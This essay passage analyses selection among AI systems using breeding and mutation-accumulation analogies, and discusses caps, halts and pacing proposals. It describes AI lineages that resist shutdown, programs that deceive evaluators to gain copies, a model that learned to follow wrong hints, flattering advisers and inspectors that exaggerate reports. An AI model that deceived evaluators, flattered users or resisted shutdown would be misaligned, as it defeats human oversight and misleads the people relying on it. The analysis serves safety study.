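Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, they would have "gone feral", like escaped farm animals. Over many generations, this could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will keep control of how AI systems reproduce. As evidence of that control, Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 was not creating GPT-5 on its own. This evidence is now dated, since AI writes most of the new code at one leading developer, although people still decide what to release.

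They add that highly intelligent AI systems that controlled their own reproduction would probably plan it instead of leaving it to blind competition. That may be right, but humans would then no longer choose the selection criteria.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of one round of selection with the equation

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the average of their whole generation. The response, R, is how far the next generation's average exceeds that of the parents' whole generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit.

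Suppose a developer scores its AI systems for honesty and the average is 50 points. It builds the next generation from systems that average 60, so S is 10. If h² is 0.3, the next generation averages 53, a gain of 3 points. The other 7 points came from things the successors do not inherit, such as easy test questions. At that rate, a gain of 30 points takes ten generations.

In the Price equation, the selection term here is 10 and the transmission term is −7. An exact copy of a program is as honest as the original but doesn't inherit its luck on the test. Noisy tests therefore lower heritability even when copying is perfect, and a developer can speed up the response to selection by testing more carefully.

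Selection on one trait can also change others, which breeders call a correlated response. For an unselected trait y, the change in one generation is

R_y = (G_xy / P_x)S

P_x is the variance of the selected trait, here honesty scores, and G_xy is the covariance between the inherited parts of the two traits, here honesty and tact. If P_x is 100 and G_xy is −20, a selection differential of 10 lowers tact by 2 points a generation, even though nobody selected against tact.

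### Foxes

The best-known example of a correlated response comes from an experiment that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Novosibirsk in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. His team first excluded fearful and aggressive animals, then selected for friendliness to humans. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation bred, although *Human Social Evolution* puts the overall figure at about 10 per cent.

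The foxes' behaviour changed rapidly in the first ten generations, which *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* takes as strong evidence that the founders already carried the relevant genetic variation. The tame foxes now seek out people and play with them, much as puppies do.

*The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations the team also saw white spots, floppy ears and curly tails, none of which it had selected for. Later foxes had shorter legs and snouts, different hormone levels and a less strictly seasonal breeding cycle.

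Researchers dispute how much of this resulted from selection for tameness. Farmers had already bred the foxes in captivity for about fifty years, and some of their ancestors came from Canadian fur farms. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a common "domestication syndrome" problematic, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause. The evidence that selection changed the foxes' behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it also gave them floppy ears. The change in behaviour shows that people can reverse a population's attitude to humans within a few decades by choosing which animals breed.

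### Hens

Laying hens provide clearer evidence that the choice of criterion matters. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes fatally. If bullying helps a hen get more food, a breeder who selects the best individual layers may be selecting bullies.

Muir (1996) selected families instead, in an experiment that began in 1982 and is reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives the group size as nine and reports that mortality in the sixth generation was about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) report in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare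 issues through breeding* that the number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

A later comparison included a commercial line from the same original stock. The company had continued to select that line for the egg output of hens in single-bird cages. The commercial hens laid the most eggs when housed alone, but in cages of 12 the group-selected hens did better and far fewer of them died.

| Line | How breeders selected it | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-hen cages |
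|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Output of hens living alone | 89% |
| Control | No selection | 54% |
| Group-selected | Results of whole families sharing a cage | 20% |

These hens had untrimmed beaks and full light. Commercial farms trim beaks and dim the lights, so the figures overstate how many hens would die on a farm. The figures still show that years of successful selection for eggs made hens worse at living together.

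A hen affects her neighbours' output as well as her own. In a cage of n hens, her total contribution is her direct effect plus n − 1 times her average effect on each of the others. Suppose an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays 10 extra eggs but reduces the output of each of her eight neighbours by 2. Her total contribution is 10 − 16 = −6 eggs, although her own record looks excellent.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment that compared the two criteria in Japanese quail. Breeders selected one line for birds' direct effects on their own weight. After 23 cycles, its weight had not increased, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. A second line, selected for social effects as well, gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

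AI developers could make the same mistake if they test agents alone and then deploy them in groups. An agent that hoards computing time or passes its unfinished work to others could score well alone but damage the group's output. Testing whole groups would expose this, though it would also let a poor agent score well because the other agents in its group are good.

### When the measure replaces the aim

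The egg company measured something it wanted, but in the wrong conditions. A criterion can also fail because systems find another way to score well. For example, the 2026 experiment by Soubki and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct arithmetic, but when users' hints were often right, the model learned to follow wrong hints too.

A simple calculation suggests why. If a model can solve 40 per cent of the questions and the hints are right 60 per cent of the time, copying the hint scores better than doing the arithmetic. That training selected among answers, but selection among whole systems could have the same effect if companies copied whichever systems scored best.

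Harris examined a more worrying version in April 2026. In this variant of his model of self-designing AI, a program's success is the sum of two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

The capability part, f_C, comes from a program's real usefulness, and the deception part, f_D, comes from misleading its evaluators. Harris assumes that the two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. He keeps the two conditions under which competition froze designs: an upper limit on success and a minimum chance that any program produces a locked copy of itself.

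Under these assumptions, average capability and average deception both approach the highest levels the programs can reach. If capability can contribute at most 3 and deception at most 1, average success approaches 4, which requires the maximum of both. Even a small advantage from deception compounds. Suppose two locked lineages each get 1.5 from capability, and one also gets 0.1 from deception. If the deceptive lineage starts with 1 per cent of their combined population, it reaches half after about 71 rounds.

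Boudry and Friederich had earlier considered the objection that AI systems might hide selfish aims to survive selection. They answered that this presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain, and that they knew of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up gradually over generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Harris's programs need no selfish motive, because a habit that happens to mislead evaluators spreads by earning more copies. But his evaluators never learn, so the model leaves out the response Boudry and Friederich were counting on. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and gave them less computing power, deception would make programs less successful and selection would remove it. The outcome depends on whether detection improves faster than deception, which the model cannot show.

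Harris proposes making reproduction depend on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Deceiving a human evaluator would then not help a program reproduce. Programs may still exploit flaws in an automatic test, as he acknowledges, so the remedy removes one incentive to deceive but leaves others. It also prevents people from selecting for qualities that have no objective test, such as whether advice was kind, though they could still select for those a computer can check, such as whether a proof is valid.

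Even an accurate measure can cause trouble at its extremes. Harris shows that, under the same locking and limit assumptions, if expected usefulness to humans varies smoothly with success, average usefulness approaches the level expected at maximum success, which may not be the highest level. For example, if systems with moderate ratings give good advice and those with the highest ratings mostly flatter, selection will produce good advisers first and flatterers in the end. High average usefulness also offers little protection if a single rare failure could be catastrophic.

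### Who sets the criteria

Directed selection requires somebody to choose criteria, but the criteria can be narrow. A rule against creating successors to any system caught deceiving its evaluators would still let systems disagree about animals, art or religion. Bostrom's subsidy requires a broader judgement about which kinds of mind are worth having. A full ethical code would be broader still, and would reward systems for agreeing with whoever wrote it. An authority could also reward novelty, though this might produce less novelty than competition does.

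A broad criterion endangers reflection more than a halt would. In the arrangement with 100 equal parties, the view that nobody should build minds unable to refuse their work could spread because the parties found the arguments for it convincing. If systems were instead bred for obedience, each system that adopted this view would leave fewer successors, and the view could disappear even if it was right. Someone who expects to learn more about ethics therefore has a reason to select on few criteria.

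Narrow criteria can have broad effects. Selecting against deception might also remove tact, or a willingness to defend unpopular opinions, if evaluators mistake these for dishonesty. An authority that wanted to leave other values open would have to watch for such side effects and adjust its criteria. Breeders face this problem too. Muir and colleagues note that selecting on several traits at once changes the genetic relationships between them, which makes it hard to calculate how much weight each trait should get. A criterion that works well now may therefore need revision even if nobody's aims have changed.

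Permanent criteria would avoid arguments about revision but would preserve any mistakes. If people can revise the criteria, who holds that power matters more than the initial criteria. Companies, their customers and governments now share that power. Companies may want profitable systems and customers may want agreeable ones, so neither can safely be the sole judge.

The selected systems may also influence the revision. Muir's hens could not advise him on what to breed for, but AI systems already help people write, research and make decisions. Bostrom's worry about agents who lobby for favourable laws applies here, even if the systems never lobby openly. Suppose that reviewers want an honesty score of 80 and their systems average 50. In each generation, selection moves the average 30 per cent of the way towards the standard. The reviewers also ask the systems what standard is reasonable, and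 move it 10 per cent of the way towards the current average. The standard and the average converge at 72.5. If customers' taste for flattery also lowers the average by one point a generation, the standard never settles and eventually falls by a quarter of a point a generation. This is value drift among the reviewers, and it happens even though selection always pushes the systems towards the official standard.

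Excluding AI systems from the discussion would stop this, but people would lose good advice. It would also be hard to defend if the systems have interests, since the criteria determine which of them have successors. A compromise is to let them argue in public while humans decide, although persuasive systems could still change the standard.

Reviewers could also copy a precaution from Muir's experiment, which kept an unselected line of hens for comparison. Every few generations, they could ask stored copies of old systems and the current systems the same questions, and investigate where the answers differ. The old answers may be wrong, but the differences would alert reviewers to a change before they revised the criteria again.

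## How little must be held fixed?

Halting selection avoids most decisions about which traits to reward, but it still requires rules, and those rules might fix values without anyone intending it.

A rule of conduct differs from a value in that someone who hates the rule can still obey it. A driver who thinks speed limits are absurd can keep to them, but he could not obey a law that required him to love road safety.

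### Five things a halt might fix

A cap on copies and resources restricts only conduct, so a system can want a million successors as long as it runs only one. Counting minds would miss differences in speed, since a mind that runs ten times as fast as others does ten times the work, so it makes more sense to cap energy or computing power. But a lineage could still gain an advantage through more efficient software. If its software becomes 5 per cent more efficient each year while everyone else's stays the same, after fifty years it gets about eleven times as much done with the same energy. The authority could make lineages share such improvements, but they would then have less reason to look for them.

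A ban on attack is also a rule of conduct, although people will argue about what counts as an attack. The ban may be too weak if some technology lets a small group destroy everything, since punishment would come too late. Carlsmith pointed out that this danger could call for intrusive control even in a world without competition.

Enforcement does require a value, because somebody has to want the rules kept. The entrenchment argument assumed a single enforcer whose aims must never change, but when many parties police one another, their aims can vary more. Suppose there are 100 equal parties, and it takes more than half of them to overpower the rest. If each has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to break the rules at any given time, and they change their minds independently, the chance that a majority wants to break the rules at the same moment is less than one in a billion. No party has to hold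 the right value permanently, as long as enough of them hold it at any one time. However, parties that talk to one another may all change their minds together, and then this calculation doesn't apply.

An amendment procedure sets out how the parties make decisions without prescribing what they should want. But whoever writes it decides who gets a vote, and so whose values can change the other rules.

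A bar on power-maximising values is the only one of the five that restricts what everyone may want. Carlsmith described two ways to deal with a value system that would otherwise win. One is to prevent it from arising, which means forbidding people to create agents with such values. The other is to prevent it from growing large enough to be a problem, which could mean limits on reproduction, growth, settling space, technological progress or military power. He compared this sort of control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

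If the cap on resources works, the bar on dangerous values is only a backup. The cap also has the advantage that whoever enforces it doesn't need to know which values would otherwise win. Anyone who bars dangerous values has to identify all of them in advance, and power-maximisers are not the only agents that might outcompete good ones. Carlsmith's other examples include agents that act without much thought. Enforcing the bar also means deciding how much love of power is too much, since nearly every agent wants some resources.

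Carlsmith doubted that people could constrain competition reliably. They would need great foresight, and they would have to manage conflicts within the constraining system and prevent value drift without preventing growth and learning. He also doubted that they would like the result. Supporters of more control usually imagine the best version of it, but they might get a totalitarian one, or a world with the faults of guilds and monopolies, which do poor work and keep newcomers out. These doubts apply most to controls on technology and on what people may create, and less to a cap on shares, although even a cap requires inspectors.

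### Five value systems under one cap

Suppose five parties live under a single rule. Each may run 1,000 minds and use a fifth of the available energy, and nobody can buy, win or seize more.

| Party | What it wants | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure-seeker | As much pleasure as possible, in any mind | Spend its whole share on pleasure |
| Artists' group | To make good work and show it to others | Nearly everything it did before |
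| Missionary faith | To convert everyone | Preach to all the other parties |
| Power-maximiser | Growth and resources for their own sake | Use its fixed share more efficiently |
| Suffering-seeker | As much suffering as possible | Torment up to 1,000 minds of its own |

The pleasure-seeker gives up the chance of having everything, but it might gladly accept that. If the five parties were equally strong and a war between them burned a tenth of the energy, each could expect an average of 18 per cent from fighting, which is less than the 20 per cent it gets under the cap.

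The artists lose little unless they want to carve planets. The faith may do very well, because if it persuades all four of the other parties, the entire energy supply will serve its aims, even though no lineage has gained minds from another. The sect that regards copying as holy would fare much worse.

Because the power-maximiser cannot pursue its central aim, it always has a motive to look for loopholes, such as the gap between energy used and work done. The others would have to watch it more closely than they watch the artists.

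The suffering-seeker is more troubling because it can pursue its aim successfully. A ban on attack would protect the other parties' members, but not the minds that the suffering-seeker creates in order to hurt them. Most people would want a further rule against torture. Carlsmith noted that sadistic values are not necessarily competitive, and that people might want to prohibit them for other reasons. The case for banning torture therefore comes from concern for the victims. The ban would restrict conduct rather than values, since a party can want suffering without causing it, but the parties would have to agree about which minds matter. A halt on selection could last without this ban, though few people would want to live under such a halt.

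### Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect

The cap applies equally to everyone but suits some parties much better than others. Political philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about the state, which many liberals think should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Patten defines a policy as violating neutrality of aim if its purpose is to make some idea of the good life more or less successful. It violates neutrality of effect if it has that result, compared with some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset it.

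The cap is not neutral in effect, but the philosopher John Rawls thought no society could be. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals will die out where everyone has equal liberties. Rawls accepted that people might regret losing some ways of life, but he did not think the loss was unjust in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside.

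Whether the cap is neutral in aim depends on why people adopt it. It is neutral if five parties agree to it because war is wasteful, even though the power-maximiser suffers most, but not if four of them impose it to keep the power-maximiser from winning. Those who want to halt selection often have both motives.

Patten proposes judging policies by neutrality of treatment rather than neutrality of aim. Neutrality of treatment requires policies to accommodate different ways of life equally. A government might establish the majority's religion only to make citizens respect the state. Its aim would be neutral, but members of other religions would rightly say that it had favoured one religion. If a town lets any group book its sports field, it treats softball and cricket equally, even if there are too few cricketers to make up a game. The cap also treats parties equally, since each gets the same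 allowance, whatever it wants to use it for.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that neutrality is an illusion. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) defends this view and recounts Raz's example of a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Uruguay trades with neither country but could supply something that only one of them lacks. Whether it hinders that country or stays out of the war by sending nothing depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. The effect of the cap also depends on the baseline. It takes a great deal from the power-maximiser compared with open competition, but open competition itself takes a great deal from everyone else compared with equal shares.

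Raz also used a story about a father who refuses to intervene when his children quarrel. The father may be neutral, but the older and stronger child will win. Leaving AI systems to compete is neutral in the same way, and it also affects which values succeed, so a critic cannot object to halting selection on that ground alone.

Iwasa adds a numerical argument about the level of the cap. If one party wants everyone's allowance to grow by 2 per cent a year and another wants 10 per cent, 6 per cent is equally far from both. But if a third party wants 6 per cent, no figure is equally far from all three. This is a very demanding idea of neutrality, because a vote or a compromise could be fair even if it left some parties closer to what they wanted than others.

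Raz also distinguishes between a policy's effect on people's chances of living by the values they have and its effect on which values they adopt. This distinction seems more important here. The cap leaves most of the five parties free to live by their present values, but it may also change what later generations want. Systems that grow up in a world where nobody can expand may find expansion unattractive. The halt would then influence values even without a rule about them, and nobody could prevent this entirely.

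Patten admits that his kind of neutrality rests on a non-neutral value, namely that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of the good. He therefore excludes views hostile to other people's opportunities. He argues that people who hold such views contradict themselves if they demand respect they would deny to others. This argument works against a sadist who appeals to fairness, but a power-maximiser can try to take more without appealing to anything.

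The people who design a halt therefore choose a value, roughly that different value systems should have room to coexist. The parties need not share this value. They can obey out of self-interest, as the pleasure-seeker does, provided enough of them have a reason to enforce the rules.

### Selection among ideas, departments and means

Even a perfect cap on lineages leaves ideas competing for believers, which can happen without any change in the total number of minds. Suppose that among 100 minds, ten belong to a missionary faith, ten hold a rival creed, and the rest are undecided. The two creeds are equally convincing. Each time an undecided mind hears either one, it has a one-in-fifty chance of converting, and no member ever leaves. But each member of the missionary faith preaches to ten minds a year, while each member of the rival creed speaks to one. When nobody is left undecided, the faith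 has about 88 members and its rival about 12.

Selection among ideas favours creeds that include an instruction to spread them, just as selection among lineages favours systems that want copies of themselves. An idea could therefore be "power-maximising" even if nobody who held it wanted power. The arrangement in which each party regularly hears one other party's case would remove the advantage missionaries get from spending more time preaching, but not any advantage they get from having more persuasive ideas. Removing that too would require stopping minds from changing one another's opinions, which would also stop most reflection. The strong claim is therefore largely right about ending selection among ideas, which would come close to fixing values. But the case for halting selection among AI lineages doesn't require ending selection among ideas.

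Competition also occurs inside organisations, and an essay in the magazine Palladium argues that this makes a singleton impossible. Any large agent has to divide its work among parts, and the parts compete for resources even if they agree about ultimate values. For example, a state's army, intelligence agencies and industries each want a larger budget. The essay argues that once they have no outside enemy to unite them, their rivalry eventually turns into war, which destroys any value that does not help someone win.

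The mechanism is real, but the essay's conclusion is too strong. The essay relies partly on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself but do not show that departments must go to war. Governments have kept their departments from fighting for centuries at a time, though never for close to a million years.

A more likely problem is slow growth inside the body that enforces the cap. Suppose that this body has two teams of AI inspectors, equal in size, and expands each team's budget according to how many violations it reports. If an honest team grows by 2 per cent a year and a team that exaggerates grows by 5 per cent, the second will be more than four times as large as the first after fifty years. If the teams spend their budgets on more copies of themselves, this is the kind of selection that the halt is supposed to prevent. Fixed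 budgets would stop it, but the body could then no longer reward good inspectors.

Means can also turn into ends. A man who saves for his retirement may come to love saving so much that he never spends the money. Carlsmith observed that valuing useful things for their own sake can be a competitive advantage, so selection tends to produce agents that do. Ending competition removes that advantage, but habit or training can still cause the change. It would do little harm in one of the five parties, which would still have only a fifth of the energy. It would be much more dangerous in the enforcer, which needs power to keep the peace and might come to care more about the power.

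It therefore seems that a halt must apply inside the enforcer and inside any group large enough to overturn the cap, but need not apply inside other parties. The pleasure-seeker could choose among its own 1,000 minds however it liked. This would permit a good deal of selection within each party, and some might develop ugly internal politics. Preventing that would require giving every mind one successor, so that no party could replace a bad worker with a copy of a good one. Few people would accept that restriction to solve a problem that the cap already confines to individual parties.

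### Expiry dates and protected clauses

A temporary halt requires much less to stay fixed. At the earlier repeal rate of one in a thousand per year, a rule has about a 95 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, and nobody's values need to stay stable for millennia. But a patient power-maximiser can wait for the halt to end, and if everyone knows the end date, all the parties have a reason to arm in the years before it. A temporary halt is therefore most useful if the parties expect to agree on something better before it expires.

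People have tried to put some constitutional rules beyond change. The framers of the United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress end the import of slaves. This protected a great wrong for two decades, until Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. The Constitution also says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That protection has no expiry date and still stands. Some lawyers think that, because the clause does not protect itself from amendment, one amendment could repeal it and a later one could change the Senate.

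The Honduran constitution closed this gap. It banned presidents from serving a second term, forbade any amendment to that ban, and forbade any amendment to the article protecting it. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the president won a second term in 2017. The constitution left no way to amend the ban, but the ban still depended on judges who were willing to apply it.

AI enforcers might apply such clauses far more faithfully than human judges, which would make protected rules more secure and any mistakes in them more harmful. Definitions are especially likely to become outdated. Palladium's essay argues that any value system changes the world and so undermines its own assumptions, as happened to the 18th-century American idea of liberty. A cap written for separate minds could become meaningless if minds learned to merge and divide at will. If nobody could amend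 the definition of a "copy", the enforcer would have to either apply the word beyond its original meaning or forbid merging.

High thresholds and long delays may be better than an absolute ban on amendment. Suppose that ending the halt takes two votes held fifty years apart, each with a two-thirds majority, and that passing fashions produce such a majority 5 per cent of the time and die out within a few decades. Fashions alone would then carry both votes only about once in 400 attempts, but a conviction that lasted fifty years would succeed. This arrangement fixes nothing permanently, including the halt, though a mistaken repeal might still be irreversible.

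### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, stresses that this is not a call for a pause. The signatories want governments to be able to "buy time" if AI systems begin to improve themselves faster than people can understand or control them. They want a coordinated way to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone.

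The signers do not agree about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of the more than 1,200 signers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. This is modest evidence that people can support a limit on rivalry without agreeing on its purpose, though so far they have agreed only to a short, non-binding text.

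In September, Amodei published a more detailed plan. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes his aim as slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the steps. Companies would give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do it too. Leading developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Rival governments would then try to reach increasingly difficult agreements, first on banning uses such as making biological weapons, then on testing systems before release, and finally on a "speed limit" for systems that improve themselves.

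These steps don't prescribe what AI systems or people should ultimately value. People with different values, such as a Buddhist, a utilitarian and a shareholder, could all accept a speed limit. In that respect the proposals resemble a treaty against a wasteful race, and they support the view that people can restrain competition by regulating conduct.

But selection would continue under a speed limit, because customers would still choose which models to run, and the developers of the most successful ones would still earn more and build more. If every company released new models half as often, selection might act half as fast, but it would favour the same traits. A speed limit could even help whoever was ahead when it took effect, since rivals would find it harder to catch up. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Amodei's plan also includes strict limits on exports of AI chips, which would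 restrict some competitors' resources but not others'.

Testing models before release would change which traits selection favors. If a regulator blocked every model that helped people make biological weapons, only models that refused such help could have customers. This would be directed selection with a very narrow criterion, and the models that passed would still compete on everything else.

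## Do values decay when selection is relaxed?

Rules that limit only conduct leave AI systems free to change their values, possibly for the worse. Hanson and Millidge both expect norms to deteriorate once competition no longer tests them. Biologists have tested a similar idea by breeding animals and microbes for many generations under very weak natural selection.

### Mutation accumulation experiments

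Cells occasionally make mistakes when they copy DNA, and most mistakes that have any effect are harmful. Selection normally keeps these mutations rare, because their carriers leave fewer offspring. In a mutation accumulation experiment, researchers start many separate lines from one ancestor and choose the parents of each generation at random. They keep every line tiny, often a single animal or a brother and sister, because chance outweighs selection in a small population. If a line's only parent carries a harmful mutation, no healthier rival's offspring can take over.

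Matsuba, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Invariance (?) of Mutational Parameters for Relative Fitness Over 400 Generations*, bred tiny nematode worms that can fertilise themselves. Every four or five days they moved one young worm from each line to a fresh plate, where it produced the next generation. In lines this small, a mutation could reduce fitness by about a fifth and still pass to later generations almost as easily as a harmless one. Some selection remained, because a sterile worm could not continue its line. When a worm was sterile, the researchers went back to a worm from the previous generation.

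Researchers in these experiments usually measure fitness by the number of surviving offspring, and they need unmutated ancestors for comparison. *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (Chebib, Jonas and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The team bred 55 lines of mice by mating brothers with sisters for 21 generations, over about seven years. The average litter grew by 13.5 per cent in that time. But mice descended from embryos frozen near the start, living in the same laboratory at the same time, had even larger litters. Some improvement in the laboratory had hidden the genetic damage.

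Litters in the mutated lines were about 3.6 per cent smaller than in these controls, a loss of roughly 0.2 per cent per generation. The uncertainty range for the loss per generation includes both zero and about 0.7 per cent.

### How fast fitness falls

The figure for nematodes is more precise. Matsuba's group let mutations accumulate in 100 lines for 250 generations, then picked five of the fittest lines and five of the least fit. To test whether fitness declines faster as mutations build up, they split each into 48 new lines and continued for another 150 generations. Fitness then fell by about 0.12 per cent per generation, almost exactly the rate in the first part of the experiment. The unfit lines declined somewhat faster than the fit ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Matsuba and colleagues mention one similar experiment, on fruit flies, in which the decline accelerated.

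The rate of decline in fruit flies is disputed. Early experiments by Mukai and Ohnishi suggested that the flies' viability fell by at least 1 per cent per generation. Critics suspected, as they later did with the mice, that laboratory conditions had changed. *Rapid mutational declines of viability in Drosophila* reanalyses the old data with a method that such changes should not affect, adds a new experiment, and defends the claim that the decline is rapid. Chebib and colleagues still consider the high figure open to challenge.

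Microbes are harder to shield from selection, because a single cell grows into a colony of millions before the next transfer, and faster-growing cells come to dominate it. *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments* reports that the average growth rate of 22 lines of *E. coli* fell, but ten lines were growing faster than their ancestor after 40 transfers, and seven still were after 80.

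In *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (2024), Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues measured the growth of tiny yeast colonies by filming them through a microscope. The 70 strains came from lines that had accumulated mutations for 2,000 generations, but each carried only about four single-letter changes to its DNA. The mutations were overwhelmingly harmful, and most had very small effects.

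Some species show hardly any decline. *Fitness Effects of Spontaneous Mutations in Picoeukaryotic Marine Green Algae* reports that in three of the four species studied, most lines had lost no measurable fitness after more than 265 generations. This may be because these algae make very few copying errors.

*Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution* describes an experiment that supports that explanation. Researchers suppressed a DNA repair gene in nematodes for 50 generations. The ancestors had averaged 464 offspring each, but the five lines the paper follows averaged 31. That is a loss of about 5 per cent per generation, some forty times the rate in ordinary nematodes, although these five lines may not be typical. When the researchers stopped suppressing the gene and let the populations expand, fitness rose again.

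Decay without selection therefore occurs in many species, but its speed depends mainly on how many errors occur and how well the organism repairs them. Even the slower rates could matter for AI, because its generations may be short. Chebib and colleagues estimate a loss of at most about 3 per cent in humans over 200 years, or only eight generations. A lineage of AI systems that replaced itself every day would go through 1,000 generations in less than three years.

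### Flies with equal numbers of successors

Most of these experiments use tiny populations, whereas a halt on selection might cover billions of AI systems. *Rapid decline of fitness in panmictic populations of Drosophila melanogaster*, by Shabalina, Yampolsky and Kondrashov, describes a closer parallel. They kept two populations of fruit flies for 30 generations. In each generation they formed 100 pairs at random, and every fertile pair contributed one son and one daughter to the next. This is almost the same as a rule that gives each AI system exactly one successor.

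The number of surviving offspring per female fell by 0.2 per cent per generation under benign conditions and by 2.0 per cent under harsh, competitive ones. If those losses compound, the flies lost about 6 per cent of their fitness over the experiment as measured under benign conditions, and about 45 per cent as measured under harsh ones. Testing the flies only under benign conditions would therefore have missed most of the decline, although Chebib and colleagues point out that harsh conditions do not magnify genetic damage in every experiment.

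According to Chebib and colleagues, the loss of fitness in nematodes essentially disappeared when mutations accumulated in a population of ten worms, because most of the damage came from a few very harmful mutations that even weak selection removed quickly. Ten worms were enough because the healthier ones could leave more offspring, whereas 200 flies were too few when each fertile pair had to leave the same number. A large population protects a trait only if the individuals that keep it can replace those that lose it, and a strict halt forbids that replacement.

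In practice, a halt to selection would probably be incomplete. *The mutation landscape of Daphnia obtusa reveals evolutionary forces shaping genome stability* describes eight lines of water fleas that researchers kept for an average of 482 generations, over more than twenty years, in conditions meant to minimise selection. Mutations that alter proteins were still much rarer than expected without selection, so selection had removed some of them. Similarly, AI systems too badly damaged to run would drop out under any rules. This would not remove subtler faults, such as slightly less concern for strangers.

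### Mutation-selection balance

When errors and selection act together, they reach a balance. Suppose that each time a system is succeeded by another, there is a probability μ that the successor loses some trait, such as honesty. Suppose also that systems without the trait leave a fraction s fewer successors than systems with it, and that nothing restores a lost trait. In a large population, the share of systems without the trait settles at

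q = μ/s

as long as s is greater than μ. If μ is 0.1 per cent and s is 5 per cent, 2 per cent of systems lack the trait at any time. If selection weakens until s is 0.5 per cent, the figure rises to 20 per cent. If s falls to zero, the trait eventually disappears. Starting from 2 per cent, half the population would have lost it after about 670 steps.

Repair can maintain a trait as selection does. If an inspector finds and restores a fraction r of the faulty systems at each step, and no system leaves more successors than another, the share without the trait settles at μ/(μ + r). With μ still at 0.1 per cent, restoring 4.9 per cent of the faulty systems at each step keeps the share at 2 per cent, as the stronger selection did. Software, unlike worms, can be restored from a stored copy, so an authority could return each damaged system to its own earlier version without any other lineage gaining.

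The main weakness in the argument that values need competition to maintain them is that inspection can also find and remove faults. However, inspection requires someone to know what counts as a fault, whereas selection among worms does not.

### Why unused traits disappear or persist

In nature, selection on a trait often weakens because the trait has stopped being useful. Whether the trait then persists depends partly on how much it reduces the organism's survival or reproduction.

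Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans and other apes cannot, because a gene needed for it no longer works. The usual explanation is that our ancestors ate so much fruit that losing the gene did them little harm. This kind of loss happens as damage accumulates, and it can be slow.

The Mexican tetra is a small fish with sighted populations in rivers and blind populations in caves. Eyes and the parts of the brain that process vision use a lot of energy, so a cave fish that does not develop them may survive better when food is scarce. Selection could then remove the eyes much faster than random genetic damage would. Biologists debate how much of the loss is due to saved energy and how much to other causes, such as genes that affect both the eyes and some useful trait.

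Other traits last long after they stop serving their original purpose. The North American pronghorn runs much faster than any predator it now faces, and one explanation is that its speed evolved to escape predators that died out thousands of years ago. A trait may persist because it does the animal little harm, because few mutations can damage it, or because it depends on the same organs as something the animal still needs.

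AI values could follow any of these patterns. Honesty might persist if a system needs the same habits to keep its own records accurate. A value that matters only in rare situations, such as willingness to refuse an illegal order, might decay for years before anyone noticed.

Cave fish are an imperfect comparison, because darkness ended selection for sight but not selection for saving energy, while a full halt on selection among AI systems would end both kinds. A system that spent a tenth of its budget on checking facts would have as many successors as a careless one, so competition could not eliminate the habit for being expensive. The system's owner might still train it out to save money, or the system might drop it on its own. But a halt would protect expensive values from one of the fastest ways of losing them, and Hanson gives this benefit little weight.

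### Copying and learning

Suppose that every system has one successor, that 0.1 per cent of successors lose a particular value at each step, and that nothing restores it. After 1,000 steps, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of lineages still have the value. After 5,000 steps, fewer than 1 per cent do.

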